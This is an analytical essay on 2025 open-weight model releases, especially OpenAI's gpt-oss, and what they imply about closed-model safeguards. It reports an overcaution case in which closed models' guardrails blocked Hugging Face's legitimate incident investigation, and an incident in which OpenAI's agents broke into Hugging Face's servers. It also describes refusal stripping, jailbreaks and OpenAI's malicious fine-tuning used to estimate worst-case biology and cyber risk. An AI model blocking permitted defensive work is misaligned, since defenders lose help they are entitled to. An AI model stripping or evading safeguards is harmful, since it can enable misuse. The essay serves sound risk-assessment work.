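# Frontier developers' open-weight releases of 2025 and what they imply about the worth of closed-model safeguards

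## Open weights, closed models and what a safeguard is worth

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users reach it only through a chat application or a programming interface. The developer can therefore safeguard the model by filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse and blocking the people responsible.

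In 2025 several companies that run safeguarded services of this kind also released model weights. DeepSeek published R1 in January; Google, Meta and xAI released Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Grok 2.5; and in August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two months earlier, according to a 2026 OpenAI post on cyber capabilities, the company had announced stronger safeguards because its models were nearing a level of biological capability that it treats as dangerous. A company that releases weights while strengthening its safeguards raises the question of how much harm it thinks those safeguards prevent.

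### What a download contains

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters, comes as a file of about 61 gibibytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone who downloads the file avoids that expense and can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own examples, at far lower cost.

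The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes people adapting open-weight models to languages that large companies neglect, tuning them for legal drafting or medical notes, and keeping sensitive data on their own machines. In the same way, a person with bad intentions can train away a model's refusals or train it towards a harmful task, and the developer will never see it happen.

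Publishing a model's weights does not make it open source in the usual sense. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers who call a model open withhold other parts, such as the training data. But the weights are the part that matters for misuse, because they are what a person needs to repurpose the model. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. The paper cites the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence explicitly forbade this.

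A developer also cannot take back weights it has released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delist a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a motivated person will find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. To correct a flaw, the developer can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix the flaw for every user at once.

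### Which safeguards survive publication

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, describes three kinds of claim a developer might make about malicious users. The first is that they cannot get the model to help them, because it refuses and keeps refusing when they try to persuade it. The second is that monitoring will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The third is that the people who have access to the model can be trusted with it.

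Monitoring, restricted access, filters, account bans and the power to withdraw a model all require someone between the user and the model, so a developer cannot apply them to copies that people run themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case from 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Had the same people run a downloaded model on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no account to ban and probably nothing to learn from. A business that builds a product on open weights can add its own filters, as OpenAI advises some gpt-oss users to do, but someone intent on misuse will not.

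The safeguards that remain when a developer releases a model's weights are those trained into the weights themselves. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model, late in its development, for declining harmful requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, review earlier attempts to make such training resist tampering and conclude that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo it. Once one person has removed a model's refusals, they can share the altered model with everyone else. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for models altered in this way.

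Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text before training begins, so the model never learns it and a later attacker has nothing to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about dual-use biology removed. Their strongest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to about 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. That was more than ten times as long as models protected only after training, and filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities.

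A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack combining retrieval with fine-tuning. Their models were also small and deliberately undertrained, and the unfiltered one answered only about half the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss-120b, but that model is about seventeen times larger, and the experiment does not show how well filtering protects a model of that size.

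### Why a refusal test says little about a modified model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. The larger model gave a safe answer in roughly 98 to 99 per cent of cases in each of four categories, about the same as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. The score is less informative for gpt-oss, because a serious attacker will quickly remove its refusals, while every o4-mini user is subject to them. The test also doesn't show what gpt-oss would have answered when it refused.

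In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that assessors should measure what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. They recommend that developers simulate the tampering themselves. They also point to evidence that the "safety gap", the difference between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model stripped of them, widens as models grow, which would make refusal tests more misleading with each generation.

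OpenAI's framework has the same rule. Its testers are supposed to approximate the full capability an adversary could bring out, and to fine-tune the model if the company intends to release the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, since techniques for getting more out of a model keep improving. This matters more for an open release, because the weights will still be in circulation when better techniques arrive.

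Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four tiers by skill and resources: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of a model developer. An ordinary user can still benefit from a professional team's skill, because the team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for anyone to download.

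### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the High threshold

Even if the tests show that a modified model would give real help to someone attempting an attack, whether publishing it does harm depends on what it is compared with. Absolute risk is the total risk the model poses, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is what the release adds to the risk from existing models and tools. A dangerous model may have almost no marginal risk if an equally dangerous one has been on the internet for months.

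OpenAI's framework is the best-known standard for judging a model's absolute risk. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the framework's High level if it could significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes.

- In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help in creating a known threat to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
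- In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

OpenAI may not deploy a model at this level until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. A further level, Critical, also requires safeguards during development. The threshold is imprecise because an internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether a model has reached it from all the evidence, treating test scores only as indications. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also finds the cybersecurity definition vague and worries that a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates anything.

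Under its biological definition, OpenAI measures the help a model gives against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, so a model can count as High even if a dozen equally capable open models exist, whereas the baseline in a marginal test rises with each release. OpenAI applied both tests in the gpt-oss model card. It asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and answered no to both.

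Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together cause a substantial increase in total risk. A developer that applies the marginal test by always comparing its model with the last release will not detect this increase.

### A formula for the value of safeguards

OpenAI's framework also has a clause about its rivals. If another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reasons, the baseline risk in the world could rise and its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. OpenAI might then relax its requirements, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it acknowledged the change publicly, and that it stayed more protective than the other developer. A simple model puts the reasoning behind this clause into symbols:

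**Value of safeguards = H(C) − H(max(R, O))**

- H(c) is the expected harm when people who want to misuse AI have help of capability c. It rises with c, or at least never falls.
- C is the closed model's full capability, as it would appear in a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to comply with every request.
- R is what a misuser still gets from the closed model with its safeguards on. R is well above zero in practice: Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.
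- O is the capability of the best open-weight model, after a capable attacker has modified it.

The formula takes the larger of R and O because a misuser will use whichever helps more. It applies as long as C is above both. Once O reaches C, the value is zero because a misuser can download everything the safeguards withhold. Better filters lower R, which adds value while O is still below R. Once O exceeds R, the formula gives no value to further tightening, because the misuser would already be using the open model.

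An open release changes O. Let M be the capability of the released model after hostile modification, and suppose M is below C. The expected harm available to misusers rises from H(max(R, O)) to H(max(R, O, M)). This difference is the marginal risk of the release, and it equals the value that the closed model's safeguards lose. Much of the loss may fall on other companies, because the release makes their safeguards less valuable too. Over a series of releases, the small differences add up to the whole rise in H, which is the compounding that Bengio and colleagues describe.

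The shape of H matters as much as the order of the letters. If OpenAI has put its thresholds in about the right place, H is nearly flat below High and rises steeply above it. A company could then publish a model safely below High and guard another above it without contradicting itself.

The formula leaves out several things, and most of the omissions make safeguards look less valuable than they are. The largest omission is detection. R counts only the help that got through, but a person who misuses a closed model also risks a ban and a report to the authorities, and the developer learns something from the attempt. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so fewer people can reach O than the formula assumes, although stripped copies posted by others narrow the difference. One omission makes safeguards look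 more valuable than they are, because they sometimes obstruct defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked the work as a suspected attack. The formula also treats capability as a single number, although a model may be strong in biology and mediocre at breaking into computers.

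### What a decision to publish can reveal

A company's decision to publish weights shows little by itself about how much the company values its own safeguards, because different beliefs can lead to the same decision. The company may think that M is too low to matter in absolute terms, in which case it can consistently place a high value on the safeguards on a stronger closed model. Or it may think that M is dangerous but adds nothing to what open models already offer. That belief is more awkward for the company because it implies that safeguards on any closed model of about the same strength are worth almost nothing. Or the company may have published for commercial reasons without ever measuring M.

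A company's public position on open weights does not show whether it has a high or low opinion of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The signatories conceded that open models carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on Anthropic's website that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that testing should decide whether a given model adds risk. Better evidence is what each company measured before it published weights, and which protections it kept in place elsewhere.

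## OpenAI's gpt-oss: measuring the model after hostile fine-tuning

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Both are text-only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI trained them to search the web and run code. The smaller one has 20.9 billion parameters and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a good laptop has. In OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the larger one came close to the closed model o4-mini.

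OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. As released, gpt-oss-120b fell short of the High level in all three areas. But anyone could retrain the model after downloading it, so OpenAI also had to find out how dangerous retraining could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI did this through malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Acting as an attacker would, the team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, then tested both. OpenAI did not release the weights of either version.

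The team did not try the same fine-tuning for self-improvement. To reach High in that category, a model would have to help every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant. The team thought gpt-oss was too far below that level for a little extra training to matter. They also left out gpt-oss-20b because it is the weaker of the two models.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

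Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They assume that this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could do that would gain little from the release.

That assumption is less certain than it sounds. If an H100 chip rents for two dollars an hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI spent training gpt-oss-120b would cost about 4 million dollars, which is within the attacker's hypothetical budget. The attacker therefore mainly lacks expertise, data and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run.

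The team gave this attacker the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, which is probably better than the tools a real attacker would have. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in this way before release, so the team expected further training to improve particular dangerous skills but not to change general ability much. On the four-tier scale of Tse and colleagues, the imagined attacker has the resources of a professional team and the methods of a model developer.

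If an attacker this strong cannot bring gpt-oss to High, weaker attackers should not be able to either. This inference holds only if the team found the best methods available.

### Removing the refusals

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and after some mild tuning it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had already used the same procedure to make helpful-only versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent.

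Training gpt-oss not to refuse changed its scores less than one might expect. Before that training, it refused at a substantial rate on only one of the four biology tests that Wallace and colleagues report on in most detail, the one that asks openly about biological threats. The other three ask about skills and procedures that legitimate scientists also need. In the cybersecurity tests gpt-oss never refused, and o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison, refused 0.7 per cent of the time.

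This also matters for the value of safeguards on closed models. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still answers questions that look innocent, and a patient misuser can get a good deal of help that way. In the formula for the value of safeguards, R (what a misuser still gets from the guarded model) may be close to C (its full capability) for such work, unless other safeguards such as monitoring prevent this. A real attacker would presumably have to ask less innocent questions at some point, where refusals would matter more.

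### Training and testing for biology

For the biology model, the team focused on web browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that it substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. They trained the model to alternate between reasoning and searching. They also trained it on public and in-house biology and chemistry questions, and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which it had trailed experts most in early experiments. A novice probably could not have assembled some of this data, which the team takes as a further reason to regard its result as an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

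OpenAI compared the models with human experts on five tests. When a model had a browser, the testers blocked websites that might have contained the answers.

- The tacit knowledge test is a multiple-choice set that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. It asks for things that people usually learn only by working in the field or by running a procedure themselves. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent. The experts' consensus, meaning the answer that most of them chose, was right 80 per cent of the time. Every model that OpenAI tested beat the single expert and none beat the consensus.
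- ProtocolQA presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error in it, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which are harder to guess, and had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them. The median expert scored 42 per cent, and OpenAI also uses a higher expert baseline of 54 per cent. Every model scored below both.
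- TroubleshootingBench measures much the same skill with material that no model can have seen in training. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, with three questions on each about something going wrong. Twelve experts answered one question per procedure, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4 per cent. Every model scored lower.
- Gryphon Free Response consists of long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Another model grades the answers against a detailed rubric. Experts scored about 20 per cent. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, and the fine-tuned version passed the experts.
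- A virology test from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risk, asks 350 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The average human score is 40 per cent, and all the models scored higher.

The models were good at recalling and combining written knowledge, even when it was obscure, but bad at working out why an experiment had failed. This weakness matters a lot in OpenAI's assessment because its biological threshold concerns novices who want to create a threat, and novices need help most when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss cannot process images, which limits its use in laboratory work that requires visual observation.

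Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on the tacit knowledge test and below it on the other internal biology tests in their paper. They had removed o3's refusals too, and they treat that version as an upper limit on what someone could get out of the closed o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, and less came from the specialised biology training. People routinely strip refusals from open models and post the results, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use a browser, so a much less capable attacker than the one OpenAI imagined could probably achieve most of the worst-case capability. But the same finding suggests that the worst-case estimate is fairly stable, since a lot of extra training added only a little capability.

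OpenAI also tried using more computing power on each question by having the model answer it many times independently and taking the most common answer. This did not raise the model's score further on the tacit knowledge test.

### SecureBio's tests and the halved biology data

Wallace and colleagues also worked with SecureBio on four automated tests, which cover the knowledge needed to work with selected human pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. For virology, they used the 101 questions that need no image from an updated version of the test described above. The average expert had scored 22 per cent on the full updated set.

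Averaged over the four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, the May 2025 version of R1, when that model had a browser. The comparison with R1 is uncertain because OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product whose makers had implied that it ran on R1, instead of building its own browsing version of R1.

Besides running these question sets, SecureBio gave the model biological design tasks and had people probe it by hand. Based on all this testing, OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better than R1-0528 without fine-tuning but fell short of o3 in reliability and depth. So the fine-tuned model could match o3 on short questions with fixed answers and still be less useful to someone working on a long project.

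The study also provides evidence on whether a developer can protect an open model by limiting what it learns. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual weight. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, which does about equally well on general tests. If halving the data had weakened gpt-oss in biology, o4-mini should have scored higher there once both models had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and found no such advantage.

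They conclude that cutting the data brought no easy gain in safety, but also that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. The evidence for both conclusions is thin, because the two models differ in other ways and the comparison tests only the halving of the biology data, not the filter that OpenAI also applied. The result does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering helped. Their strongest filter removed every document it flagged, whereas a model that sees half as much biology may still see enough to learn it.

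### Cybersecurity

OpenAI expects the worst harm from hacking to come from skilled groups that use AI to automate their operations. The tests therefore measure whether a model can break into a system by itself, so a model that can only help a programmer would score badly.

The team trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which a player exploits a deliberately flawed program or breaks a piece of encryption to recover a hidden string of text. The training challenges ranged from high school to university level, with some unrated, and the team kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a browser and a terminal with standard security tools. Because solutions to public challenges are easy to find online, the team had o3 list the websites that carried them. They blocked those sites and any page that contained the answer, and saw no cheating.

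After the hostile fine-tuning, the model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. OpenAI reports in the model card that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

The other test, the cyber range, consists of five emulated computer networks in which the model must plan and carry out a complete intrusion. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues did not measure human performance, but they expect that a security professional could complete all five ranges and most of the puzzles. They also say that the ranges are simpler than a real company's network. A score of zero is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks skills an autonomous attacker would need, though a good score would not prove that it had reached High.

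The two changes that had helped most in biology did not help here, because there were no refusals to remove and the browser was of little use. OpenAI found that the fine-tuned model did not even try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and that browsing turned up something helpful only 4 per cent of the time. The failures came mostly from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss hard on skills like these, so further training on security puzzles could add little.

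The team tried other ways to raise the score, such as training the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3 and having it propose several next steps and choose the best. They also looked at how much repeated attempts would help. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

Repetition is the method that a patient attacker would find easiest, so the authors estimated how far it could go. They fitted this curve to their scores:

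**Share of challenges solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α measures how much the attempts differ from one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt helps less. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in ten succeeds. The model then solves 75 per cent of the challenges after about 13 attempts if α is 1, and after about 173 if α is 0.5.

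Using the values fitted to gpt-oss, OpenAI's paper estimates that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. The estimate is naive, as the paper acknowledges, because the curve always approaches 100 per cent even though the model might never solve some challenges. A chart caption in the same paper gives a different target, hundreds of attempts to reach 50 per cent.

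Whether a few hundred attempts would deter anyone depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine can fail 366 times unnoticed, but an attack on a live network would probably set off alarms long before that.

### Where the paper and the model card differ

Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, while OpenAI used the released version for the model card, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable. This may be why the fine-tuned model scores a point above o3 on tacit knowledge in the paper but below o3 in the card. The gap is small enough that chance could also explain the difference.

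The documents conflict more seriously on the cyber range results. In the paper, every model scored zero unless it had hints, which implies that at least one succeeded with them. OpenAI reports in the card that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". A hint here is a rough plan for the intrusion. A model that can carry out a human's plan could save a skilled attacker a lot of work, even if it couldn't devise the plan itself. Whether any model succeeded with hints therefore matters for the part of OpenAI's High threshold that concerns bottlenecks to attacks at scale, but neither document resolves the discrepancy.

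The paper also labels the 54 per cent baseline on ProtocolQA as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, while the card labels it as a consensus score. The difference does not affect the findings, because every model also scored below the median expert.

### Why OpenAI placed the fine-tuned model below High

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that applies the Preparedness Framework, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the framework's High level in biology or cybersecurity even after robust fine-tuning. Much of the evidence was a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was on the whole no better than o3. In testing, it also could not debug laboratory procedures as well as experts do or complete an intrusion.

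The comparison is only as reliable as OpenAI's assessment of o3, which the company chose as the reference model instead of the newer ChatGPT agent. Because that assessment is a matter of judgement, there is no figure for how much more capable gpt-oss would have to become before the conclusion changed.

The conclusion looks better supported for cybersecurity than for biology. No model could complete even the easy cyber ranges unaided, and every method of improvement failed. In biology, the fine-tuned model already outperformed experts on some tests, and the conclusion depends heavily on troubleshooting. OpenAI names biology as the area in which gpt-oss was most capable.

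If OpenAI is right that gpt-oss falls below the threshold at which it requires safeguards, it could release the model and still think highly of those safeguards. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, weeks before it released gpt-oss.

### A baseline that moved during the study

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by asking whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues gave this question more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases because nobody can intervene once the weights are public.

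When the study began, the main open model for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528. Two strong Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the study, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. According to OpenAI, these two models had improved so much that gpt-oss no longer advanced the frontier significantly. The results Wallace and colleagues describe are more mixed.

| Biology test | Closest open model tested | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b by comparison |
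|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Kimi K2 | About equal |
| Gryphon Free Response | R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Within the margin of error of all three |
| ProtocolQA | R1-0528 | Slightly better |
| TroubleshootingBench | None close | Better than all three, by a statistically significant margin |
| SecureBio's four tests | R1-0528 with browsing | About 3 to 5 points better on average |

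The tacit knowledge test was the only one where one of the newcomers matched gpt-oss and R1-0528 had not. gpt-oss stayed ahead on the two troubleshooting tests, which measure the skill that kept it below High. SecureBio had finished its analysis before the newcomers came out, so nobody ran its four tests on them. OpenAI relied on its own follow-up comparisons instead.

The conclusion also depends on the version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues ran the rival models without browsing, and on most tests at least one open model performed at or near the level of the released gpt-oss when it also had no browser. The fine-tuned gpt-oss with a browser was generally the strongest open model in the study. Wallace and colleagues therefore concede that the release may add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but not a substantial amount.

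Had OpenAI finished its study before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, it would have had to defend the release mainly by comparison with R1-0528, which SecureBio had found to be behind gpt-oss. By releasing those two models, other developers raised O, the capability of the best open model in the formula, and so reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although its weights were just as dangerous as before. The reduction was real, because a misuser had more models to choose from by August. But the answer to the marginal question depended partly on when OpenAI asked it, whereas the verdict that gpt-oss was below High did not. OpenAI's study recommends that developers also consider absolute risk, because a series of small advances could carry open models to High.

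*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* originally stated in its abstract that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the ICLR 2026 conference version instead states that the findings led the authors to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The newer wording makes a broader claim about the world than test scores alone can support.

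### What could make the estimate wrong

The most important omission is that the team fine-tuned only their own model. They did not give R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking the same training or tools, so they compared gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning with rivals close to their released form. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do after an attack. With equal treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss would have added less, so the comparison errs toward overstating the risk that gpt-oss adds.

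Other limits may instead have led the team to underestimate what gpt-oss can do. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. The cybersecurity data, for example, contained many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model used its tools through simple programs, and other researchers have had better results with systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. The team also grants that an attacker might gain something by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, although their comparison with o4-mini suggested that extra biology training might bring no quick gain. A stronger attack would raise the absolute risk of gpt-oss, and would also raise the marginal risk unless it helped the rival models just as much.

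The scores are noisy. Some have margins of error several points wide, as large as the differences under discussion. Most of the tests are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a multiple-choice score is only distant evidence of whether a model could help someone build a real weapon, and it could overstate or understate that ability. Test scores also leave out practical matters, such as how often a model invents facts or how easily people can run and retrain it. Ease of use may matter for gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single graphics processor.

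Outsiders cannot check most of this. The team described its training only in general terms, to avoid instructing attackers, and withheld the fine-tuned weights. The outside evidence is mainly SecureBio's tests and a few reviews of the method. One of the reviewers, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI has since relied on the estimate to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a family of open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI used no additional biological or cybersecurity data to train them, so it decided that the earlier worst-case work covered them as well. That is reasonable if the original estimate was close to the true ceiling, but if the team missed a better method of attack, the estimate is too low for both families of models.

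## What outside reviewers found in OpenAI's method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its plan for malicious fine-tuning. In the model card, OpenAI says their job was to "independently review and validate" the method. METR described a much smaller job in its own account, published in October 2025.

### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, not gpt-oss. They also had an hour to question the study's authors. According to METR, OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b afterwards, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

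Because of that order, the reviewers could still influence the experiments, but they had to judge the method without any results for the model OpenAI was about to release. SecureBio later tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss itself, and METR checked its most urgent recommendations against the published study.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could propose. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, either bring out more of the model's dangerous capabilities or add a test, and require no more than 14 business days and only data that OpenAI could obtain. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model would measure uplift more directly than any set of questions, but it would be very hard to organise and finish in that time.

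OpenAI did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily and publishes the weights for others to build on. Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless training in science or security can make a model more dangerous as a side effect, but they estimate only what their hypothetical attacker's resources would allow. Because nobody can withdraw the gpt-oss weights, a better-funded company could make the model more dangerous years from now without meaning to.

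METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR reports that the review led to one material edit but did not change its conclusions. Its discussion of OpenAI's criteria for the High level originally mentioned differences between the early draft and the published study. OpenAI asked METR to remove that passage because drafts are confidential, so readers cannot learn what changed. METR remains least satisfied with the criteria for High.

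### How much of the advice OpenAI took

OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. METR submitted 17 of the recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. METR understood from the model card that OpenAI had incorporated 9 of its 17, but METR's own table adds up to 8.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented, by METR's count | All implemented, by METR's count |
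|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

One recommendation probably explains the difference. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed and leaves it out of its count.

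The overall totals are also inconsistent, so "11 of 22" is a rough figure. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and 6 of the 12 urgent ones, that leaves 5 recommendations for SecureBio and Kang but 6 urgent ones, which is impossible. Perhaps some of the advice overlapped and OpenAI merged the duplicates, keeping the more urgent label.

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted most of the suggestions for bringing out the model's abilities but only a third of those for additional tests. OpenAI also adopted some suggestions only in part. For example, METR wanted charts showing how scores in both biology and cybersecurity rise with more computing power per question, but it marked this as done based on a chart for one test.

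Still, the review improved the study. In response, OpenAI added training data on debugging laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and tried a stronger setup for the cybersecurity model. It also added TroubleshootingBench, on which the fine-tuned model scored below the experts but above rival open models. The first result is evidence that the model is below High, and the second is the best evidence that the release added something new.

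### The test that kept o3 below High

METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's threshold for High. When METR began its review, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification seemed to depend heavily on this one test. OpenAI's version of the test also turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

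One urgent recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it is an imperfect measure of the troubleshooting a real project would require. OpenAI declined, arguing that the test gave a safety signal no other test provided and that removing it would leave a major gap.

That is a fair reason to keep a test, but keeping ProtocolQA also helped OpenAI's case. o3 beat the experts on every other biology test, so without ProtocolQA OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why o3 was below High. The case for gpt-oss would have been weaker too, since it relied on the comparison with o3. TroubleshootingBench partly addresses this concern, because both models also fell short of the experts there. The verdict no longer depends on ProtocolQA alone, though it still depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to troubleshooting.

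OpenAI has not explained how it sets that weight. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and available safeguards. METR raised the matter again after the study came out, and OpenAI said it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry, meaning that it wrote down in advance which results would count as High. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure it had followed.

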